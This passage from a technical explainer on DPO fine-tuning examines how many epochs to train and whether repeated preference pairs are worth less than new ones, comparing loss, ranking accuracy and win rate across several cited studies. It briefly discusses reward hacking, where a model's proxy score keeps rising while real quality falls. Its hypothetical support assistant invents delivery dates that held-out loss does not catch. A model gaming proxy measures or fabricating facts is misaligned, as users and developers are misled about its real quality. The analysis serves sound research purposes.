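Another weakness of raw ranking accuracy is that DPO changes it very slowly. For the gadget pair, the reference model's log-probability was −80 for the cheerful reply and −20 for the curt one. Reversing that order requires a log-ratio gap of more than 60. With β = 0.1, this means a margin above 6 and a loss below 0.0025. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that if the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response exceeds that for the chosen one by c, the raw ranking becomes correct only when the loss reaches −log σ(βc) or less. In the earlier idealized calculation, where one pass brings the margin to 0.85, reaching a margin of 6 would take about 187 passes.

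When validation loss was lowest in their training runs, Pythia 2.8B had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Raw ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after validation loss had started to rise, so by the time more passes had corrected the rankings on training pairs, the model was overfitting.

One of the hardest pairs was a conversation about virtual private networks in which the user has just said they will check a review site. The chosen response is a long paragraph of further advice, and the rejected response is "You're welcome." The reference model's log-probability for the short reply was about 458 higher than for the long one. At the best checkpoint, the loss on this pair was 3.05, which corresponds to a margin of about −3. Training had moved the model in the wrong direction here, even as its average loss fell.

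Raw probabilities also favour short responses, because every extra token lowers a response's total probability. This helps explain why the same model can score so differently on two measures of accuracy. Zephyr ranked all its training pairs correctly by margin after one epoch. When Chen and colleagues tested its published DPO version by raw probability on a separate set of human-labelled pairs, it ranked only 42% correctly, or 54% after they adjusted for length.

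### Why a falling held-out loss can mislead

Held-out pairs can reveal memorization, but they consist of existing responses, usually from other models or an earlier version of the same one. As DPO changes the model, its own answers may become less similar to those held-out responses.

The support assistant might start telling customers that their gadgets will arrive tomorrow, without checking their orders. Its loss on held-out pairs about deliveries may still fall, because it is getting better at ranking cheerful replies above curt ones. If none of the replies in those pairs contains an invented delivery date, the loss won't reflect the new fault, though a judge who read the assistant's actual answers would notice it at once.

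Other imperfect measures of quality have the same problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how a high score on such a measure often goes with real quality early in training but becomes unreliable once the model moves into poorly covered regions. This is consistent with raw ranking accuracy and win rate rising together at first and diverging later.

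Rafailov and colleagues suggest a more specific, token-level mechanism. In their interpretation, DPO implicitly gives each token a value, which includes an estimate of how good the possible continuations are. The estimate is β log Σ exp(value/β), summed over every possible next token, including tokens that never follow that text in the data. Nothing in the data corrects the values of those unseen tokens.

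An error in one of these values matters more when β is small. Suppose there are ten possible next tokens, all with a true value of zero, and the model overestimates one of them by 1. With β = 1, the error raises the estimate for the preceding token by 0.16. With β = 0.1, it raises it by 0.77, because the formula then comes close to taking the highest value. The model can therefore fit the recorded comparisons well but still tend to choose poor continuations when it generates text. The researchers offer this as a possible explanation but did not test it directly.

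### Signals that track the model's own answers

Accuracy appears to be more useful while the model stays close to its reference model. Chen and colleagues tested this by varying the reference model's weight in the DPO loss, where 0 removes the reference model and 1 gives ordinary DPO. They trained Pythia 2.8B for five epochs at each of nine weights, the largest being 2, and compared the best model from each run. At weights of 1.25 and above, raw ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction. A developer who relies on accuracy should therefore also track KL divergence from the reference model, and trust gains in accuracy less as it grows.

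Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs that use the model's next-token probabilities and need no judge. One is a fall in entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread, across the ten most likely tokens. To see why a fall can be bad, take a position where only two tokens are plausible and the chosen response uses the first:

| Probability of the token in the chosen response | Probability of the other token | Entropy (bits) |
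|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.47 |

As the chosen response loses probability, entropy first rises, then falls once a different token becomes more likely than the chosen one. Shi and colleagues regard this reversal as an especially strong warning, because the model now favours tokens that the chosen response did not use.

The other sign is a fall in the total probability of the ten most likely tokens, which means the model is choosing unlikely tokens more often. If that total drops from 99% to 95% at every position, the chance that a 100-token answer contains only top-ten tokens drops from 37% to 0.6%, if the developer samples from all tokens. This can cause the model to switch languages partway through an answer, for example. Shi and colleagues report that both signs accompanied falling performance under different forms of regularization. Their runs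 lasted a single epoch, though, so the signs still need testing on repeated pairs.

Measuring win rate directly avoids having to infer answer quality from loss and accuracy. Zhang and Ranganath prove that improving the DPO objective does not necessarily improve win rate, and they recommend choosing between DPO checkpoints by win rate. This takes more computation than held-out loss because the model has to write new answers at every checkpoint and a judge has to compare them. The judge's biases also affect the choice.

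Sampling error can make the selected checkpoint look better than it is. Suppose five checkpoints are equally good and the developer tests each on a separate set of 256 prompts. The highest of the five win rates will be about 3.6 percentage points too high on average. Retesting the chosen checkpoint on fresh prompts removes this bias, and using four times as many prompts halves the random error.

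## Do second and later epochs improve the model's answers?

Later epochs sometimes improve the model's answers, up to a point that varies between studies. The strongest *Zephyr* model was trained with DPO for three epochs. In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot to avoid forbidden topics and measured small gains from the second and third epochs. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) found that forecasting accuracy leveled off only at the fourth or fifth epoch.

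By contrast, Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, found no gain after the first epoch. Barla and colleagues found that win rates rose for a few epochs and then dropped. In the table, LoRA (low-rank adaptation) means that the researchers froze the original model and trained a small set of added parameters.

| Study | Model | Data | β | Learning rate | Epochs | Measure | Outcome |
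|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Zephyr* | Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback, about 64,000 pairs | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 and 3 | MT-Bench score; AlpacaEval win rate | 7.00, then 7.34; 86.07%, then 90.60% |
| Castricato and colleagues | OpenHermes 7B | 162,000 conversations about forbidden topics, 96% of them for training | 0.5 | Not given in the paper | 0 to 3 | Share of replies that avoid the topic | 65.6%, 80.2%, 81.2%, 82.8% |
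| Turtel and colleagues | Phi-4 and a DeepSeek-R1 model, both 14B | 9,427 forecasting questions, one pair each | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁵, LoRA | Checked after each epoch | Forecasting accuracy | Plateau at epoch 5 (Phi-4) and epoch 4 (DeepSeek) |
| Just and colleagues | Mistral 7B Instruct, DPO with added explanations | Orca, 12,000 pairs | Not given in the paper | Not given in the paper | 1 to 3 | Win rate over a plain DPO model | 76%, 75%, 74%; with longer explanations 74%, 71%, 74% |
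| Barla and colleagues | Four models, 7B to 34B | UltraFeedback | 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁵, LoRA | Checked after each epoch | AlpacaEval 2 win rate over the starting model | Rise for a few epochs, then a drop |

### Zephyr's gains after the first epoch

Zephyr's developers first gave Mistral 7B, an open base model, one epoch of SFT on about 200,000 dialogues. For DPO they used UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had scored four models' responses to each prompt. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and they picked the rejected one at random from the other three. These are the scores at each stage:

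| Stage | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 6.64 | 85.65% |
| After one DPO epoch | 7.00 | 86.07% |
| After three DPO epochs | 7.34 | 90.60% |

The first DPO epoch barely changed the AlpacaEval win rate. Almost all of the improvement came in the second and third epochs, when the model already ranked all its training pairs correctly. A developer who had stopped training because of that perfect ranking would have missed most of the improvement.

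The standard errors on the two DPO win rates are 1.2 and 1.0 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the gain of 4.5 points is about 2.8 times its standard error, so it probably isn't due to the choice of prompts. However, the standard errors don't include variation between training runs, and *Zephyr* gives only one score for each setting.

The MT-Bench gain is less certain. The developers scored models trained with different numbers of SFT and DPO epochs, and the scores ranged only from about 6.98 to 7.26. The best model had one SFT epoch followed by three DPO epochs. The final model used the same recipe but has a published score of 7.34, which suggests that retraining or regrading can shift the score by about 0.08, roughly a quarter of the gain between one DPO epoch and three. MT-Bench also has only 160 questions. If individual grades had a standard deviation of 2 points, the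 difference between two models' averages would have a standard error of about 0.22, compared with a measured gain of 0.34.

The benefit of extra DPO epochs also depended on the SFT stage. When the developers trained the SFT model for more than one epoch, longer DPO training made the results worse. One epoch of DPO on the base model, without SFT, did worse still, with an MT-Bench score of 4.76 and an AlpacaEval win rate of 31%, partly because the model learned the chat format poorly. The developers don't explain why extra SFT reversed the benefit. Perhaps the SFT model had already overfitted before DPO began, but they didn't test this.

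None of this shows that repeating the same pairs caused the improvement. At a batch size of 32, the three-epoch run made about 6,000 updates and the one-epoch run about 2,000, and the learning rate fell more slowly in the longer run. The developers could have separated these effects by pairing the chosen response with a different lower-scoring response on each pass, since UltraFeedback has up to three for each prompt. That run would have been just as long without repeating a pair.

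### A later decline on the same data

Barla and colleagues also trained on UltraFeedback with β = 0.1. Two of their four starting models were SFT models that the Zephyr team had published. After every epoch, each DPO model answered the 805 AlpacaEval 2 prompts, and Llama 3 70B Instruct judged its answers against the starting model's. For every model, the win rate rose during the first few epochs and then fell substantially.

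This may not conflict with *Zephyr*. Zephyr's developers never trained past three epochs, so they could have stopped while the win rate was still rising or near its peak. Their result supports a second and third epoch for that recipe but isn't evidence about a sixth. Most of the low-β runs by Rafailov and colleagues peaked within the first epoch, so the peak doesn't always come after several.

Barla and colleagues also found that stopping at the lowest held-out loss would not have given the best win rate. Higher losses tended to go with better win rates. Chen and colleagues had found the same problem on a single model.

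These curves show only roughly how many epochs are best. Barla and colleagues used one random seed. The rise and fall appears in four models, so it is unlikely to be an accident of that seed, but the win rate could easily peak at a different epoch with another seed. With one checkpoint per epoch, they could also have missed a higher peak partway through an epoch. A win rate near 75% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so chance can change which of two neighbouring epochs scores higher.

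All the models used LoRA, which trained only about 0.5% to 1.5% as many parameters as the full model has, so it's unclear whether full fine-tuning would peak earlier or later. The experiments also didn't compare repeated pairs with fresh ones, so the decline could come from repetition, moving too far from the reference model, or both.

### Gains on narrow tasks

Castricato and colleagues wanted a chatbot to follow an instruction such as "don't discuss American universities" and offer help with British ones instead. They had a language model write conversations that ended with the chatbot mentioning the forbidden topic, and then rewrite the last reply without the mention. They used the original reply as the rejected response and the rewrite as the chosen one.

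The first epoch raised the success rate from 65.6% to 80.2%, which is 85% of the total gain over three epochs. The second added 1.0 percentage point and the third 1.6. The paper reports an error of 0.8 points for a similar rate on a test set made from the same share of the data. With a similar error here, the second epoch's gain could be chance. The two later epochs together added 2.6 points, about 2.3 times the standard error of that gain, so a small real improvement is more likely.

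This gain is more convincing because the training and validation conversations covered different pairs of topics, so memorizing which topics to avoid would not have helped. The measure was also simple, since GPT-4 only had to decide whether a reply mentioned the topic. On 200 examples, it agreed with two human annotators 98.5% and 94.5% of the time.

Even so, Castricato and colleagues used one epoch for their final models because they wanted the chatbot to stay useful for other purposes. They don't report whether the second and third epochs would have harmed its general ability. The first epoch did not consistently lower MT-Bench scores, which rose from 5.19 to 5.28 for the 7-billion-parameter model and fell from 6.28 to 6.09 for a 13-billion-parameter model.

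Turtel and colleagues worked on a different narrow task, predicting the outcome of questions such as "Will Sam Altman attend presidential inauguration?" They had each model write two lines of reasoning for a question, each ending in a probability, and used the one whose probability was closer to the outcome as the chosen response. For example, if the forecasts were 4% and 8% and the event did not happen, the response with the 4% forecast was the chosen one.

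Accuracy improved until the fifth epoch for Phi-4 and the fourth for the DeepSeek model. The paper doesn't say which questions this accuracy was measured on. If they were the test questions, using them to choose the number of epochs would somewhat inflate the final scores.

The final test used 2,300 questions that resolved after all the training questions. It measured the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores 0.04, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

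| | Starting model | DPO with random labels | DPO with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.221 | 0.214 | 0.200 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.197 |

The control models went through the same process, including the news summaries in the prompts, but were trained on random labels, which carried no information about which forecast was better. Phi-4 showed about a third of the improvement even with random labels, so that part can't have come from learning which forecasts were more accurate, while the rest depended on the labels. The control doesn't test whether four or five passes over these pairs taught the models more than one pass over four or five times as many questions would have.

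Training also made the forecasts more extreme. For the DeepSeek model, the share of forecasts with a Brier score below 0.05 rose from 23.2% to 32.8%, while the share above 0.5 rose from 7.5% to 8.5%. The gains outweighed the losses here, but if further passes kept making the forecasts more extreme, the losses could grow to match the gains, because the Brier score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Average accuracy might then level off even as both shares kept rising.

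### Flat results with written explanations

Just and colleagues added an explanation to each preference pair of why the chosen response was better. They also added a term to the DPO loss that trains the model to write this explanation. With short, general explanations, the model beat a plain DPO model 76%, 75% and 74% of the time after one, two and three epochs. With detailed explanations, the figures were 74%, 71% and 74%. Each figure has an error of up to 3 percentage points, so the results show no clear change with more epochs.

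They suggest, without testing either idea, that the model may have learned the preferences well in the first epoch, or that better explanations might make further passes useful.

This result is hard to apply to ordinary DPO. The extra term is a form of SFT, so each new epoch repeats imitation training as well as preference training. The paper also doesn't specify how long the plain DPO opponent trained in each comparison. If it always trained for one epoch, the flat win rate means the later epochs didn't help. If both models trained for the same number of epochs, they could have improved or deteriorated together without changing the win rate.

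The judge's instructions may also have hidden a change. GPT-4o was instructed to pick the more "helpful, harmless, and concise" answer, and on Orca the plain DPO model's answers were more than five times as long on average. Brevity may account for much of the win rate, and one epoch could be enough for a model to learn to write shorter answers.

In another experiment, Just and colleagues trained separate models for one epoch on between 1,000 and 12,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The plain DPO model's win rate over the SFT model fell as the number of pairs grew. The researchers suspect overfitting and a tendency to exploit response length. Since adding new pairs was enough to lower the win rate on this dataset, the later decline that Barla and colleagues found on UltraFeedback is weak evidence that repetition itself is harmful.

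### What could explain the differences?

Part of the disagreement comes from counting in epochs. Five passes over 9,427 forecasting questions make about 47,000 pair presentations, fewer than a single pass over UltraFeedback. By that count, Phi-4 reached its plateau before Zephyr finished its first epoch. A single pass over the forbidden-topic conversations may have involved more than twice as many presentations as one over UltraFeedback, which could be one reason the second pass brought so little improvement. But the number of presentations can't be the whole explanation. Just and colleagues found no gain between 12,000 and 36,000 presentations, a range in which the forecasting models were still improving.

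**Prior SFT** is the only explanation in the group that researchers tested by varying it together with the number of DPO epochs. For Zephyr, prior SFT determined whether longer DPO training helped or hurt. The test covered one base model and one pair of datasets, so the best number of SFT epochs may differ for other models and datasets.

Barla and colleagues used a learning rate 20 times Zephyr's and made about 1,000 updates per epoch with a batch size of 64. Even if their rate averaged only half the stated value, the sum of the learning rates over one epoch's updates would be more than three times the sum for Zephyr's whole run. That would be consistent with an earlier decline, but LoRA and full fine-tuning respond differently to the same learning rate, so these sums don't show which models moved further from their reference models. Turtel and colleagues also used LoRA, with a learning rate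 five times that of Barla and colleagues, and reported a plateau instead of a decline. Training the same model at several rates, and measuring both win rate and KL divergence after each epoch, would properly test the effect of learning rate.

Castricato and colleagues suggest that their β of 0.5 may explain why the second and third epochs added so little. This is plausible because a larger β makes a pair's gradient shrink faster as its log-ratio gap grows. At a gap of 10, the gradient is only about an eighth as large with β = 0.5 as with β = 0.1.

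The task may also have had little room left for improvement. On the test set, GPT-4 mentioned the forbidden topic in 13% of its replies, while the 7-billion-parameter DPO model did so in 17%. Castricato and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment with a smaller β, so their suggestion remains a guess. β also can't explain why *Zephyr* and Barla and colleagues got different results, since both used 0.1.

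**Label noise.** Those two studies also share a dataset, so label noise doesn't explain why one recommends three epochs and the other found a decline. In theory, wrong labels should make repetition more harmful, and the rewritten replies in the forbidden-topic data probably had few of them. The forecasting labels, however, were noisy by construction. Suppose an event has a true probability of 30% and the model offers forecasts of 30% and 50%. The worse forecast will be labeled "chosen" whenever the event happens, which is three times in ten. Turtel and colleagues still saw gains for several epochs. Liu and colleagues trained on flipped labels but didn't measure answer quality, so their runs don't show how noise affects the best number of epochs.

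**Narrow and open-ended tasks.** Neither narrow-task study reported a decline. This may be because their labels and final measures reward the same thing, such as avoiding a topic. In open-ended chat, a preference label summarizes many qualities at once, and the model can keep getting better at one while losing another. But the studies may also have missed a decline because of what they measured. A chatbot that got worse at everything except avoiding forbidden topics would still have scored well on topic avoidance. No study in the table gave the same model both kinds of task and compared the curves.

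GPT-4 supplied the scores behind Zephyr's preference labels and also graded the finished model. If two more epochs taught the model GPT-4's preferences, its benchmark scores would rise even if people saw no improvement. *Zephyr* acknowledges that GPT-4 favours verbose answers and models trained on its own output. Barla and colleagues also trained on GPT-4's labels but used Llama as the judge, which may reward those preferences less. Scoring the same checkpoints with GPT-4, Llama and people would settle the question, but neither group did this. Judge bias can't explain every gain in later epochs, though, because the forecasting gains were measured against real-world events, without a judge.

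### How many epochs do recent recipes use?

OpenAI's worked example and the experiments in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, both from 2025, use two epochs. Turtel and colleagues found that accuracy stopped improving at four and five epochs. In 2026, Barla and colleagues compared their own method and two alternatives to DPO, each at the epoch with its best win rate. This avoids penalizing a method for an arbitrary stopping point, but they chose the epochs using the same benchmark as the final comparison, which tends to inflate all the scores.

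Castricato and colleagues (2024) tried three epochs but settled on one to preserve the model's general usefulness. Just and colleagues (2024) used one epoch for their main experiments, in line with their baseline methods.

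## Is a repeated pair worth less than a new one?

A developer can train on 60,000 preference pairs once or on 20,000 pairs three times. Both runs take about the same computation, but the first needs 40,000 more pairs. Whether the extra pairs are worth buying depends on how much a model learns from a repeated pair compared with a new one.

The value of a repeated pair can be expressed as an exchange rate between repeats and new pairs. If three passes over 20,000 pairs produce a model as good as one pass over 40,000, the 40,000 repeats in the second and third passes improve the model as much as 20,000 new pairs would. Each repeat is then worth half a new pair.

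Sampling error is one reason to expect a repeated pair to be worth less than a new one. It shrinks with the square root of the number of independent pairs, so a set of 60,000 has about 42% less of it than a set of 20,000, and extra passes over the smaller set can't make up the difference. A second pass could still help, because the model may not learn everything a pair contains from one pass at a low learning rate. Only an experiment can show how much less a repeated pair is worth.

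### What a fair comparison would require

With batches of 32, both runs would make 1,875 updates. Each run would need its own learning-rate schedule and equally thorough tuning. The 20,000 pairs should be a random sample of the 60,000, so that both sets have the same sources and quality. Drawing several samples would show how much the result depends on which pairs are drawn. The researchers should also save checkpoints after the same numbers of updates in both runs, choose one from each run by win rate on one set of prompts, and compare the chosen models on another set.

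A new pair can share its prompt with an old one, so a third run would be useful:

| Run | Prompts | Unique pairs | Epochs | Pair presentations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts | 60,000 | 60,000 | 1 | 60,000 |
| New responses to old prompts | 20,000 | 60,000 | 1 | 60,000 |
| Repeated pairs | 20,000 | 20,000 | 3 | 60,000 |

A limited search turned up no DPO study that compared new pairs with repeated ones under these conditions, though one may exist.

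*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) comes closest to matching the amount of training. Its proposed method learns from comparisons between preference pairs and was trained on twice as many examples as the original pair dataset contains. To check that the longer training didn't explain the method's gains, the researchers gave ordinary DPO and the other baselines a second epoch on UltraFeedback. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, DPO's score on RewardBench, which tests how well a model ranks responses, fell from 75.46 to 73.33. Its accuracy on test pairs fell from 71.15% to 68.36%.

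The best baseline win rate was 61.3% after one epoch and 59.5% after two. The new method reached 62.4% after one epoch on its larger set, which suggests that repeating pairs was less useful than the method's extra examples. But the method also used a different loss, so the comparison doesn't show how much a repeated pair is worth relative to a new one.

### More pairs for the same prompts

There is more evidence on new responses to old prompts. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training language models, describes an experiment on UltraFeedback, which has four responses to each prompt. The developers formed additional pairs from those responses to make datasets of 64,000, 180,000 and 383,000 pairs. All three had the same 64,000 prompts, and the largest contained almost all six possible pairs for each prompt.

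On average, the model trained on 383,000 pairs performed about as well as the one trained on 64,000. As the number of pairs per prompt grew, scores fell slightly on AlpacaEval and on the reading and arithmetic tests DROP and GSM8K. In a separate experiment, adding pairs with new prompts noticeably raised scores on several benchmarks. The developers concluded that collecting unique prompts was more worthwhile than making more pairs from old ones.

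The six pairs contain less information than their number suggests. Their labels all come from four scores, so if the judge overrates one response, it can wrongly win all three of its comparisons. The extra pairs also tend to have less contrast. The usual recipe always uses the best response as the chosen one, but the full set includes pairs where the third-best response beats the worst, and training on these teaches the model to prefer a mediocre answer. The flat result could therefore come from weaker pairs as well as from repeated prompts. Repeating a strong pair exactly might do better or worse.

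Another *Tulu 3* experiment allows a rough comparison with exact repeats. It trained on UltraFeedback using a form of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the length of the response. The score was 57.3 after one epoch and 53.4 after three, with the other listed settings unchanged. Three epochs present about 190,000 pairs, counting repeats. One pass over the 383,000-pair set would present twice as many, yet the average score there barely changed. This suggests that repeated pairs did more harm than different pairs on the same prompts. But the two experiments may have used different batch sizes and starting models, and lowering the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁷ raised the three-epoch score to 56.1.

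In *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), Ant Group's Ling team also tried adding responses to existing prompts, sampling them at different temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's output is). Performance was slightly worse than with the original dataset, and the team recommends diverse, unique prompts instead. The paper gives no figures for the decline, so readers can't judge whether chance could explain it.

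Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, tested the same idea on a much smaller scale. They trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to continue Shakespeare's sonnets from the first three lines. The chosen response was Shakespeare's own continuation, and the rejected one came from the model. They scored the model's continuations with chrF, which measures how many short character sequences a continuation shares with the original.

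| Pairs | Prompts | Best epoch | Gain in chrF over SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 97, all seen in SFT | 2 | 0.19 |
| 65 | 65, none seen in SFT | 4 | 0.28 |
| 325 | The same 65 | 0 | 0 |

No measured checkpoint of the 325-pair run improved on the starting model. Feng and Yang attribute this to the narrow set of prompts, but the 65-pair and 325-pair runs also differed in the amount of training between checkpoints. The 65-pair run was at its best after 260 presentations, and the 325-pair run had passed that point by the end of its first epoch. The 325-pair run might have improved and then declined before the first measurement.

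Four passes over 65 pairs did better than one pass over 325 pairs on the same prompts, but the experiment is far too small to establish that exact repetition is better than new rejected responses. The development set had only 12 poems, and the largest gain was the same size as the standard deviation of the SFT model's results across generation seeds.

### New pairs can stop helping too

Adding new pairs does not always improve a model, so repeating pairs may make sense even when new ones are affordable. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) found that scores on AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose with the size of the preference dataset until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs. Beyond that, more data lowered the scores or made no difference, and the best amount depended on the task.

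An exchange rate between repeated and new pairs is harder to define when adding new data can lower the score. Suppose a single pass scores 60 with 50,000 pairs, peaks at 63 with 90,000, and falls back to 60 with 150,000. A run on repeated pairs that also scores 60 could be equivalent to either 50,000 or 150,000 new pairs. If it scores 64, no amount of new data matches it. The rate can also differ between tasks, because 90,000 pairs might be too many for one benchmark and too few for another.

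The limit also makes it harder to tell what repetition does. A larger dataset usually means more updates as well as more variety, so scores could fall because the model has moved too far from its reference model. Repeated pairs would cause the same problem if they added as many updates. The researchers would therefore need to compare 20,000 pairs with 60,000 at several lengths of training, including some before and after the peak.

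The content of the new pairs also matters. The best mixture in one set of *Tulu 3* experiments had an average score of 62.27. Adding pairs written to teach instruction following lowered it to 61.99, and adding pairs built on conversations left out of SFT lowered it to 61.55. Both drops are small, but in neither case did adding new pairs improve the score.

New pairs can also repeat the same misleading pattern. Some developers build pairs without a judge by always taking the chosen response from a larger model and the rejected one from a smaller model. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, analysed what happens when the two models have different writing habits. If a stylistic feature appears in a share a of the larger model's responses and a share b of the smaller model's, a classifier that looks only at that feature can identify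 the chosen response with accuracy

1/2 + |a − b| / 2

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, choosing the response with bullet points, and guessing when both or neither have them, matches the label 75% of the time. This rate doesn't depend on the number of pairs, so collecting more from the same two models won't weaken the shortcut. More pairs tend to average out random labelling errors, but not this bias.

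Curci and colleagues tested this by keeping the prompts fixed and training for 1,000 updates in batches of 128. For the SFT version of OLMo 2 1B, a dataset with several source models and a judge raised the average benchmark score by 4.80 percentage points. Five datasets that each came from a single pair of models lowered it by 0.14 points on average. The models trained on these five datasets nevertheless ranked their training pairs far more accurately, which is consistent with learning a shortcut.

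In a further experiment, Curci and colleagues trained four models on responses from nine models, still without a judge. For three of the four, this worked better than the average single-source dataset. For Gemma 2 2B, the average gain rose from 0.82 to 2.00 points. They also changed how they chose which model's response to prefer, so variety may not explain the whole improvement. Even so, 20,000 pairs from many sources could plausibly improve a model more than 60,000 from two. That would be a difference in data quality, which a test of repetition has to hold constant.

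### Repetition in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

Researchers have measured the value of repeated data more carefully in other stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Muennighoff, Rush and co-authors (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that about four epochs lowered the loss nearly as much as the same amount of fresh text. They estimated the effective amount of data as

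effective data = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant of about 15 that they fitted to their experiments. For four epochs, R is 3, so the repeated data is worth 3.7 times the unique data, or 93% as much as the same amount of new text. The total can't exceed about 16 times the unique data, however many passes the model makes. Kopiczko and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which the first few passes are almost as good as new text and the benefit of further passes then falls sharply.

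If the formula applied to preference pairs, three passes over 20,000 pairs would be worth about as much as one pass over 57,400 different pairs. Each repeat would be worth 94% of a new pair, so few developers would pay much to avoid repetition.

Kopiczko and colleagues' own SFT experiments favoured repetition even more strongly. They trained base models on long worked solutions with one example per update. These are average accuracies on two years of a mathematics competition and a set of graduate-level science questions, all after 51,200 updates:

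| Epochs × examples | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 8 × 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 32 × 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 × 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

For all three models, 128 passes over 400 examples beat a single pass over 51,200 examples. A repeated example was worth more than a new one here, although the smallest model got much worse after its peak. For Olmo 3 7B, held-out loss rose substantially with more epochs, even as accuracy improved. Gains levelled off around when the models could predict nearly every token of their training examples.

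Learning to finish an answer accounts for part of this. After one epoch, Olmo 3 7B completed only 24% of its answers before running out of space, compared with about 89% after 32 epochs. An unfinished answer scores nothing because it has no final result. Kopiczko and colleagues also suggest that training may bring out abilities the model already has, in which case a few hundred examples could be enough. They leave the full explanation open.

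SFT doesn't favour repetition on every task, either. Feng and Yang trained GPT-2 to recognize whether two questions had the same meaning. They compared runs of equal duration, but their results can be rearranged to compare runs with the same number of presentations. Accuracy was 86.8% after two passes over 283,000 examples and about 83.9% after 20 passes over 28,300, both of which make 566,000 presentations.

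### Does either result carry over to DPO?

DPO may show similar results because it also starts from a model with many existing abilities. If preference pairs mainly teach the model which of those abilities to use, it may need only a modest number of examples, repeated over several epochs. *Zephyr*'s gains from extra epochs are consistent with this.

But the SFT loss on an example reaches its minimum once the model gives that example a probability of one, whereas the DPO loss on a repeated preference pair can always fall further.

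Errors in the data also affect supervised fine-tuning and DPO differently. Kopiczko and colleagues found that fine-tuning on worked solutions with wrong final answers did no harm and often gave slightly better results than fine-tuning on correct ones. A wrong solution can still show the model how to set out a problem and reach a conclusion. In DPO, a pair with its two responses swapped trains the model to prefer the worse one, and repeating the pair strengthens that preference.

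Ettinger and colleagues found that SFT and DPO can have opposite effects even with the same chosen responses. They used responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to train a 7-billion-parameter model that had already completed SFT. Further SFT on those responses lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO, which paired them with rejected responses from a much weaker model, raised it to 72.9. Their explanation is that the responses were no longer good enough to imitate but still formed a useful contrast with worse ones. The benefit of repeating a response in SFT is therefore a poor guide to the benefit of repeating it in DPO.

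Another problem with the pretraining formula is that it predicts loss, which is an unreliable guide to answer quality in DPO. An effective-data formula for DPO would have to predict win rate or another measure of the model's own answers. It would also need to allow that measure to decline as pairs are repeated, whereas the pretraining formula can only level off.

### What each option costs

The *Tulu 3* developers trained their 8-billion-parameter DPO model for one epoch on 271,409 pairs, which took 10 hours on eight H100 GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price Ettinger and colleagues use to estimate their own costs, the run would cost $160, or about 59 cents per 1,000 presentations. The 60,000 presentations in the example would cost about $35, whether the pairs were new or repeated.

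Training with LoRA can cost less. Barla and colleagues needed 3.61 hours per epoch to train Llama 3 8B with LoRA on a single GPU, or about $7 at the same hourly price. Testing each new checkpoint adds to the cost, and they set aside two more GPUs to generate and judge answers. The Ling team made DPO training 3.7 times faster by packing sequences more efficiently, so the cost of another epoch also depends on the software.

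New pairs add the cost of writing and labelling them. *Tulu 3* collected four responses to each prompt and had GPT-4o rate each response on four qualities, or 16 ratings per prompt. None of these studies gives a price per labelled pair. At one cent each, the extra 40,000 pairs would cost $400, more than ten times the training bill. At $1 each, which could be cheap for a careful human judgement, they would cost $40,000.

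A developer can reduce the labelling cost by using a cheaper judge. *Tulu 3* compared five judges on the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Models trained on GPT-4o's labels averaged 57.3, while those trained on labels from Llama 3.1 70B, which anyone can download and run, averaged 56.6.

Preference pairs can also be made without a judge. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) describes training the SFT version of Tulu 3 8B on pairs with chosen responses from a 3-billion-parameter model and rejected ones from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The average score rose from 57.2 to 63.4, even though both of these models were smaller than the one being trained. Curci and colleagues' weaker results with other models suggest that leaving out the judge doesn't always work.

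Developers who regenerate responses don't have to collect new prompts, but they still have to produce and rank the answers. *Tulu 3* did this for existing datasets, using newer models and a new judge, and the resulting DPO models outperformed those trained on the original pairs. New responses to the same prompts may therefore be more useful than another epoch on the old pairs, particularly if the old responses came from weaker models.

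*DreamBoothDPO* (2025), which applies DPO to image generation, points out that the compute needed to generate images grows linearly with the number of images per prompt, while the number of possible pairs grows quadratically. Four images allow six pairs, and ten allow 45. Using four images instead of ten substantially reduced the gains. Training in more than one step with 1,000 prompts matched the results of a setup that used 4,000 prompts and more compute. *Tulu 3*'s flat results with up to six pairs per prompt are a reason not to count all 45 pairs as equally valuable, but generating more candidates also gives the developer a better chance of finding one very good response and one clearly worse.

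## Does repetition make answers longer?

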